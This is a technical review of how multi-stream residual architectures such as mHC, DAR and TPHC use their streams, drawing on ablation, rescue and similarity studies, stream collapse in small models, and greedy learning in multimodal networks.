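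These experiments show that individual sites have spare routes, but not whether any whole stream is redundant, because none of them removes a stream. Each of the four streams has the weakest route at some site. When a layer makes little use of stream 2, the stream's contents remain available to later layers, some of which weight it more heavily. Zeroing stream 2 at an early layer would delete those contents, which could do a lot of damage even if the next layer hardly reads the stream. Zhao and colleagues also didn't cut read and write routes together or keep only one route.

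### Mixing can matter in one model and be unnecessary in another

When a mixer's rows and columns sum to one, its published deviation from the identity shows how much of each stream's content comes from the others. This share averages about 9% per site in layers 0 to 21 and about 2% in layers 22 to 42. If each stream kept 91% of its own content at each of the 44 early sites, less than 2% of its original content would have stayed in it throughout. This helps explain why removing the early mixers does so much damage.

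The three experiments without mixing also allow a joint ablation test of the early and late mixers. Removing the late mixers raises the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by 0.019, removing the early ones raises it by 0.347, and removing both raises it by 0.353. The joint increase is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate increases, 0.366, so there is no sign that the late mixers compensate for missing early ones.

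A four-stream model may not need mixing, even though ablating the early mixers in a trained model has a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models from scratch, the loss was 1.561 both with the constrained mixer and with no mixing, compared with 1.579 for a single-stream model. Ablation measures what a trained model has come to depend on, but a model trained without mixers from the start can learn weights that don't need them.

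Leaving them out may even help. Constrained mixing averages the streams, which shrinks the differences between them. For example, if two streams each take 10% of their content from the other, the difference between them falls to 80% of its previous size. *oHC* (2026) points out that the identity preserves these differences.

Zhang and colleagues also trained 15-billion-parameter models with various parts of the design fixed. A fixed read map gives each stream a weight of 1/4, and a fixed write map gives each a weight of 1.

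| Read weights | Write weights | Mixing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream model | – | – | 1.678 |
| Learned | Learned | None | 1.660 |
| Fixed | Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 |
| Learned | Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 |
| Fixed | Fixed | Constrained | 1.678 |
| Learned | Fixed | None | 1.678 |
| Fixed | Learned | None | 1.676 |

Learned read and write weights lower the loss by 0.018 without mixing. Unconstrained mixing with fixed read and write weights lowers it by the same amount, and combining learned weights with mixing lowers it by 0.021. Either mechanism alone gives most of the benefit, so the two are largely redundant as design choices. However, a model trained with both may still depend on both.

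We can explain the three unsuccessful designs from the update equation. If all write weights are equal, constrained mixing can't separate streams that start as copies, so changing the read weights only rescales the layer's input. If the read weights are fixed and equal, each layer receives the average of the streams, which behaves much like a single stream with a learned write strength. Four streams therefore help little unless the model can both write to them differently and read them selectively.

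Models without mixing are also easier to analyse. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a four-stream design in which each stream only accumulates what earlier sublayers wrote to it. The developers could therefore split a sublayer's input exactly into the contributions of all the earlier ones. This split shows where the input comes from, but showing which contributions affect the output still requires an intervention.

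### A retrieval model whose streams have known uses

In most trained models, we can't independently check what we infer about use from a similarity score. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, trained models in which part of the answer is known from the design. They converted ModernBERT, a model that turns text into vectors, to mHC with two or four streams. They then trained it to find relevant documents using two scores, one based on matching words and the other on similar meaning.

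In the split version, the word score is computed from half of the streams after the last layer, and the meaning score from the other half. In the control version, both scores are computed from the average of all the streams. Each score in the split version uses the two halves completely unequally at that point, so deleting the half used for the word score can't change the meaning score.

In the last layers of the four-stream model, cosine similarity was about 0.99 between streams that feed the same score and about 0.26 between streams that feed different ones. In the control version, all the streams stayed highly similar. Linear CKA did not show the difference between same-score and different-score streams, staying close to 1 throughout the network.

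The disagreement may arise because CKA subtracts each feature's average and cosine similarity doesn't. If two streams differ only by a constant vector, their cosine similarity can be low while their CKA is 1. The same can happen if one stream is a rotation of the other. Subtracting the averages before computing the cosine similarity would help distinguish these explanations.

The split also improved retrieval. With four streams, the average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) on 13 test collections rose from 0.4410 to 0.4529. When Agarwal and colleagues retrained both versions without mixing, the scores were 0.4415 and 0.4546. As in the larger language models, streams could take on different roles without exchanging content directly.

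### Rescue in two-stream models

*Dual Attention Residuals* (July 2026) applied a rescue test to several two-stream designs. Yu and colleagues trained language models with about 500 million parameters, not counting their vocabulary, each on 10 billion tokens.

Their own design, DAR, lets a layer use stored states from earlier layers as well as the latest ones. For each stream, the layer takes a weighted average of stored states. It chooses the weights for stream 0 by comparing a learned query vector with the stored states of stream 1, and does the reverse for stream 1. In a variant called SelfKV, each stream's own states determine its weights. In another, FixedKV, stream 0's states determine all the weights, and stream 1 supplies all the states being averaged.

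After each layer's feed-forward part, Yu and colleagues kept only stream 0, kept only stream 1, or removed both, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's output. Their scores use the same formula as those of Peng and colleagues. They also computed CKA between every layer of stream 0 and every layer of stream 1.

| Design | CKA between the streams | Which stream rescues the output | Validation loss |
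|---|---|---|---|
| DAR | Low, except near matching late layers | Either one, partly | 2.653 |
| SelfKV | High across the middle layers | Mainly stream 1 | 2.678 |
| FixedKV | High between a few layers of stream 1 and many of stream 0 | Stream 1 | 2.690 |
| Two-stream mHC | High across the late layers | Either one in late layers | not reported |

SelfKV is another case of high similarity with unequal use. Its write weights are also evidence of unequal use. The gap between the two streams' weights averages 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.18 in DAR. In SelfKV, layers with a larger write gap in favour of stream 1 also tend to have a larger rescue gap in favour of stream 1, with a correlation of 0.82. In DAR the correlation is only 0.23, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 20 layers.

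FixedKV's result follows from its design. If stream 1 is missing, stream 0 has no content to supply, though it still affects which content the model retrieves. A low rescue score for stream 0 therefore doesn't mean the stream is unused.

Yu and colleagues consider the late layers of the two-stream mHC model redundant because each stream rescues most of the output. But additive effects alone can produce rescue scores of 75%, and the final normalisation can raise them further if the streams point in nearly the same direction. The scores would show that one stream compensates for the other only if they exceeded what addition and normalisation can produce.

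The negative scores for stream 1 at several middle layers of the mHC model could come from opposing effects, or from stream 1 misleading the later layers when it is the only stream left. Suppose the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Removing both streams changes these to 0.5 each, a divergence of 0.37. Keeping only stream 1 changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, a divergence of 0.55, so the score is about −50%. In Li and Janson's terms, removing both streams deletes information, while keeping only one also spoofs it.

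Yu and colleagues hoped to find partial rescue from either stream in DAR, and they call the streams complementary. But two streams with additive effects would also give partial rescue, so the scores don't establish that each stream supplies something irreplaceable.

The scores for different designs may not be comparable either. Zeroing both streams in mHC removes everything that earlier layers wrote. In DAR, later layers can still retrieve the stored states of earlier layers, unless the experimenter zeroes those too. The joint damage, the denominator of the score, could therefore reflect the loss of much less of the network's information in DAR.

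The CKA scores come from the last 128 tokens of four texts, which gives 512 activation vectors with 1,280 features each. Independent noise of that size would score about 0.71, so the scores are biased upward. DAR's low scores show that this bias doesn't make all designs look alike, but the other designs' scores could still be inflated.

Each result comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how much it would change with another random start. Yu and colleagues also chose the tests and interpreted the results while arguing for their own design. Their design's lower loss doesn't show that balanced use makes a model better. SelfKV relies mainly on one stream, yet its loss of 2.678 is well below the 2.764 of a four-stream mHC model of the same size.

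### When an attention pattern and an ablation pick different heads

The informal forum study that applied a logit lens to mHC and mHC-lite models also compared attention patterns with interventions on individual heads. It looked for heads with familiar roles, such as previous-token heads, which pass information from each token to the next. In ordinary transformers, researchers recognise these heads by a diagonal line in the attention pattern, because each token attends to the one before it.

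The study ablated each head on a sentence with repeated names and measured how much less likely the correct name became. It repeated this with all later layers frozen at their intact outputs, which isolates the head's direct effect. For induction heads, which help continue repeated text, the usual attention pattern still predicted the ablation results well. For previous-token heads in the mHC model, the attention pattern and ablation identified different heads. The heads that mattered under ablation concentrated their attention on a few tokens. This resembles the pattern around an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives a lot of attention despite having little relevant content.

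The results for mHC-lite were mostly similar, although one of its important heads had the usual diagonal pattern.

The study concluded that previous-token heads look different in mHC models. Another explanation is that the ablation test isn't specific enough. Predicting a repeated name also requires heads that find the earlier name and copy it, so removing a head can hurt the prediction even if the head never passes on the previous token. We could test for that role directly by changing only the preceding token and measuring whether the head's output changes. Without that test, the result shows only that a diagonal pattern is an unreliable way to find the important heads in these models, not what those heads do.

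### Where the models agree

Models whose streams have high CKA can use them in different ways. In SelfKV, one stream dominates. In the two-stream mHC model, rescue works in both directions, and in the retrieval model, the streams are completely split between objectives. Low similarity is no more informative about use, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash has clearly different streams but can ignore one of the four at every site with little loss.

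Stream use changes with depth in all three mHC models measured at each layer, so a single score per stream would describe none of them well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash relies most on different streams in its two halves. The two-stream model's scores are negative in some middle layers and high near the end, and the retrieval model separates its streams only in the last layers.

The evidence on mixing is also fairly consistent. Models trained without mixing do as well as those trained with the constrained version, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly needs mixing in its second half. The exception is its first half, because the later layers have learned to rely on the mixing there.

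No one has yet run the same test on all these models. Zhao and colleagues cut routes but left the streams in place, Yu and colleagues removed whole streams, and Agarwal and colleagues changed what the streams had to learn. Removing each stream and each pair of streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash would take ten runs per layer, or 430 in total if we test one site in each layer. These runs would show whether a large, fully trained model also uses its streams unequally, as the smaller models do.

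## Why does training leave some pathways little used?

The four-stream model of Peng and colleagues depends less on stream 1 than on the other streams, but nothing in its design gives stream 1 a smaller role. In a standard hyper-connected model, the streams start as copies, so differences in their roles must arise in training.

### Why the streams are interchangeable

Suppose we swap two streams everywhere in a model: in the read weights, the write weights, and the rows and columns of every residual mixer. Each layer then adds up the same terms in a different order, so its output doesn't change. Alimaskina and colleagues, who studied how small hyper-connected models use their streams, express this with a permutation matrix P, a table that reorders the streams:

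x → P x, H_res → P H_res P^T, H_pre → H_pre P^T, H_post → H_post P^T

Because P^T undoes P, the layer's new input is H_pre P^T P x = H_pre x, the same as before. Reordering the streams doesn't change the first layer's input either, because they start as identical copies. Four streams have 24 possible orders, so each trained model has up to 23 other versions that compute the same function with the streams labeled differently.

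This symmetry explains why the choice of dominant stream is arbitrary, but it doesn't imply that any stream will dominate, because equal use is also consistent with it. If a different stream dominates in each training run, averaging each stream's use across runs by label would make the streams look evenly used.

If the initial weights were the same for every stream, the streams would all get the same gradient and stay identical throughout training. Real models start with small differences in their weights. The original hyper-connections rotate which stream each layer reads, and Agarwal and colleagues give the streams slightly different random weights. These differences don't affect the output while the streams are identical, but they can affect which weights change first.

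### The proposed feedback loop

Alimaskina and colleagues suggest that a stream's small early advantage grows with depth. If layers write more to one stream, its norm (the length of its activation vector) increases. The stream then makes up more of what later layers read, so they may write more to it.

A similar loop could run over the course of training. Suppose a layer reads u = p_1 x_1 + … + p_n x_n, where x_j is stream j and p_j its read weight. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to u, the layer passes the gradient p_j g back to stream j. The loop then has four steps:

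1. Later layers give stream j larger read weights, so more gradient reaches it.
2. The write weights of earlier layers for stream j therefore change faster.
3. If those write weights grow, stream j accumulates more of the layers' outputs and its norm increases.
4. The gradient for the read weight p_j is the dot product g · x_j, so a larger stream can also make its read weights change faster.

The second and fourth steps don't guarantee growth, because a larger gradient can also push a weight down faster.

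One stream need not take over even when all the weights grow. Suppose a layer writes its output v to two streams with weights q_1 and q_2, and a later layer reads them with weights p_1 and p_2. The later layer receives (p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2)v but should receive v. Stream 1's read and write weights both start at 0.11 and stream 2's both start at 0.10, so stream 1 supplies 55% of the signal at first. We train on the squared error until the later layer receives v.

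| How the weights train | Stream 1's final share |
|---|---|
| In proportion to their gradients | 55% |
| In proportion to their gradients, with each weight passed through a sigmoid | 71% |
| In equal steps | 51% |

In the first case, both streams' weights grow by the same factor, so their shares stay the same. In the second, a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that mHC uses for its read and write weights, slows the growth of small weights, which increases the larger weight's lead. In the third, equal steps nearly remove that lead. Adam, the usual type of optimizer for language models, behaves somewhat like the third case because it rescales each weight's gradient according to the gradient's recent size. Whether the loop concentrates use therefore depends on details missing from the verbal argument, such as the function that produces the weights and the optimizer.

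The evidence for the individual links is uneven:

| Link | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Streams that are read more get more gradient | Follows from the chain rule; measured in retrieval models | How large the effect is in ordinary language models |
| More gradient leads to more writing | None | Whether write weights grow or shrink as a result |
| More writing leads to a larger norm | The same stream leads in both in small language models | How much of what layers write cancels out |
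| A larger norm leads to more reading | The same stream leads in both in small language models | Which causes the other |
| A small early lead decides which stream dominates | None | Whether the early leader usually wins |

Agarwal and colleagues computed the gradient of each retrieval score's loss separately and measured what share of it reached each group of streams. In the split model, where each score reads its own half of the streams, the gradients concentrated on the matching half in the last layers. In the control model, where both scores read all the streams, each half received about 50% of the gradient throughout.

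Some of their results don't fit the loop, which predicts that reading and writing favour the same streams. In the last layer of the split model, the read weights of the feed-forward part shifted by about 30 percentage points towards the word-score streams, while its write weights shifted by about 25 points towards the meaning-score streams. Neither set of weights shifted noticeably in the control model. However, the models had only one pass through 90,000 training pairs, which may have been too little training for a small lead to grow.

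### Stream collapse in small language models

Alimaskina and colleagues call the concentration of activity in one stream "stream collapse". They studied models built with nanoGPT, a small open-source training program. Their medium model uses mHC-lite with four streams and has 12 layers and about 120 million parameters. They trained it on about 1.3 billion tokens.

One stream quickly became dominant in the medium model. It supplied most of each layer's input, received most of each layer's output, and had a much larger norm than the others in deeper layers. Its activations also changed direction less sharply from one token to the next.

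The imbalance appeared in mHC models with two, four, eight and 16 streams. It was strongest with two streams and weaker with 16. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by contrast, the dominant stream changes with depth.

Alimaskina and colleagues trained sparse crosscoders to find out which streams contained interpretable features. A crosscoder learns one set of features that must reconstruct all four streams, with separate weights for each stream. Alimaskina and colleagues assigned each feature to the stream where its weights were largest. Most features belonged to stream 3 in the earliest layers and to stream 2, the dominant stream, from layer 4 onward.

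This rule can exaggerate concentration. Suppose four streams are identical except that one is 10% larger. Unless the researchers first scale the streams to the same size, the larger stream will have the largest weights for every feature, so the rule will assign it all of them even though the other streams hold the same information. The concentration of features may therefore partly repeat the finding about norms.

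The feature results are also observational. Alimaskina and colleagues didn't remove any streams, so we don't know how much the models depend on the dominant stream or whether another could replace it. Zhao and colleagues point out that these patterns don't establish functional redundancy.

### Freezing the mixers and making the streams differ

After the earliest layers, most learned mixers were close to the identity, so the streams exchanged little information. Alimaskina and colleagues tested how much the models needed this exchange by training only every sixth mixer and fixing the rest to the identity.

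They also tested a remedy for collapse, learned stream scaling (LSS). LSS multiplies each feature of the token vector by a trainable number that starts close to 1 and differs slightly between streams, so the streams no longer start as exact copies. This adds only 3,072 parameters to the medium model. The symmetry remains, because we can still relabel the streams if we move their scales with them.

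The table gives perplexities for the mHC-lite models on three text collections. Lower is better.

| Model | OpenWebText | WikiText-103 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, standard | 26.22 | 51.05 | 57.32 |
| Medium, most mixers frozen | 25.93 | 49.65 | 53.94 |
| Medium, LSS | 25.65 | 47.92 | 54.20 |
| Large, standard | 24.51 | 43.98 | 50.95 |
| Large, most mixers frozen | 24.54 | 44.32 | 55.15 |
| Large, LSS | 24.29 | 42.62 | 51.23 |

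Freezing the mixers slightly improved the medium model. It had little effect on the large one, except on C4, where perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15. But when Alimaskina and colleagues froze the mixers of a large model with ordinary mHC, its C4 perplexity fell from 55.39 to 51.38. These opposite results suggest that C4 scores vary considerably between training runs, so neither change is strong evidence about mixing.

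The frozen models' other weights adapted to the missing mixers during training, as did those of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained without mixing. These results therefore don't show whether the standard models use their mixers.

LSS improved every score in the table except the large model's on C4. The gains on OpenWebText are small, but the medium model's is unlikely to be due to chance. Its perplexity fell from 26.22 to 25.65, which corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.022, while the losses of five standard models trained from different random starts differed by at most about 0.003. With more training, LSS's advantage for the medium model on OpenWebText shrank but remained, going from 0.57 perplexity points at 10 tokens per parameter to 0.53 at 20 and 0.40 at 40.

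LSS also made the streams' norms much more even. This suggests that starting the streams as identical copies contributes to the imbalance, but it doesn't show that collapse had raised the perplexity. Streams that differ from each other from the first layer onward give the model more to choose from, which could lower perplexity however evenly the model uses them. A stronger test would be to remove each stream from the versions with and without LSS and compare the damage.

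### Networks with separate inputs

A network that takes both images and text can also depend mainly on one of them, but for a different reason. Its input branches differ from the start because they receive different data, often through different kinds of layers, so swapping their labels would change the function.

A network can end up using one branch more than another because that branch's input is easier to learn from. Suppose the correct output is s, one input carries 3s and the other carries s. The network multiplies each input by one weight and adds the results, and both weights start at zero. With ordinary gradient descent, the weight on the first input grows three times as fast because its input is three times as large. Training stops when the weights are 0.3 and 0.1, so the first input supplies 90% of the output and the second 10%, although either input alone would be enough.

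Both branches learn from the same error, so as the first branch reduces it, the second has less left to learn from. If the network is trained again from another random start, the same branch should usually dominate because its advantage comes from the data, whereas with copied streams a different stream could dominate each time. Repeated training would therefore help to distinguish the two mechanisms.

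Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure of this imbalance, the conditional utilisation rate. For input B given input A, it is

u(B | A) = (accuracy with A and B − accuracy with A alone) / accuracy with A and B

Suppose a network classifies 90% of examples correctly with an image and a caption, 88% with only the image, and 45% with only the caption. The rate is (90 − 88)/90, or about 0.02, for the caption given the image and (90 − 45)/90, or 0.50, for the image given the caption, so the network depends much more on the image.

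The rate is the accuracy lost in a single ablation divided by the intact accuracy. As with streams, a rate of zero can mean either disuse or redundancy. In the example with 3s and s, suppose the task were only to predict the sign of s. Both rates would be zero because either weighted input alone has the right sign, so the rates would not show the 90–10 split.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested networks on coloured digits, three-dimensional objects and hand gestures, and consistently found unequal rates. They suggested that training is "greedy", in that the network learns from one input and leaves the others underused. Because the rate takes a lot of computation to measure during training, they instead tracked how fast the network learned from each input. Balancing these speeds improved performance on new examples in all three tasks.

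More recent work has found that models combining vision and language often rely too much on language. In *Words or Vision* (2025), Deng, Cao and colleagues gave ten such models images with text that sometimes contradicted them. The models tended to follow the text, and their accuracy fell considerably when the text was wrong.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared complete models with their own image encoders. On tasks such as judging depth, the complete models did much worse than simple readouts of the encoders' activations, sometimes close to chance. The visual information was usable, but the language part didn't use it effectively. This may not be greedy learning of the kind found in 2022. Developers usually train the language part on text before connecting it to images, so it can begin with a strong tendency to rely on language.

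### What newer stream designs change

Several designs from late 2026 change how streams exchange information or receive updates. Most of the evidence for them is that they lower loss or make streams less similar, but neither result shows that a model uses its streams more evenly.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TPHC*, describe a different kind of collapse from the one in the nanoGPT models. They trained a four-stream mHC model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Its streams kept similar norms, so none dominated by size. But in the last layer they pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.985.

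Hu and colleagues attribute this to the way mHC writes to its streams, since streams that barely mix all combine the same layer outputs, only in different proportions. They conclude that all the streams remain in use, but similar norms aren't enough to establish that. If a later layer normalises its input, removing any one of these streams would probably do little immediate damage, even the one the layer reads most.

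TPHC divides each layer into four groups of attention heads or feed-forward units. Each group reads its own mixture of the streams, and the groups' outputs stay separate, so different streams can receive different updates. At the start of training, each group reads mainly from one stream and writes mainly back to that stream.

With four streams, the final similarity fell from 0.985 to 0.917 and the training loss from 2.097 to 2.082. With 16 streams, the loss fell from 2.087 to 2.067. In smaller tests, starting each group with its own stream to write to changed the loss by less than 0.001 with four streams, but lowered it by 0.004 with eight and 0.011 with 16. The benefit of unequal starting roles seems to grow with the number of streams, at least in this design.

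*cmHC* found that mixers stay close to whichever permutation their initial weights favour, even if it isn't the identity, so they mix the streams little. Its explanation resembles the feedback loop, in that the favoured permutation gets larger updates, which push its weight towards 1. Saturation may also contribute. With four streams, the favoured permutation starts with a weight of about 0.992 and each of the other 23 with about 0.0003. The gradients for those 23 are then roughly 125 times smaller than they would be if all 24 permutations had equal weight, though Adam would offset some of this.

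The method forces some mixing between streams. With four streams and the recommended setting, a mixer that would have left each stream unchanged instead takes 97% from that stream and 1% from each of the others, which shrinks the differences between streams to 96% of their size. Over 48 such steps, mixing alone would shrink them to 14% of their original size, so *cmHC* recommends forced mixing only in the first few layers.

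On OpenWebText, the smallest of three nanoGPT models had a validation loss of 3.476 with mHC-lite, 3.474 with four streams and no mixing, and 3.469 with forced mixing in the first two layers. For the largest model, the loss was 3.190 with forced mixing and 3.191 without any mixing, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. Stronger mixing made the streams more alike, so exchanging more information doesn't necessarily give them more distinct roles.

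Other designs replace averaging altogether. *oHC* restricts the mixers to rotations, which can have negative entries and preserve the streams' combined size. Unlike averaging, a rotation can always be undone, so it loses no information. But the read weights still determine how much of that information each layer takes in.
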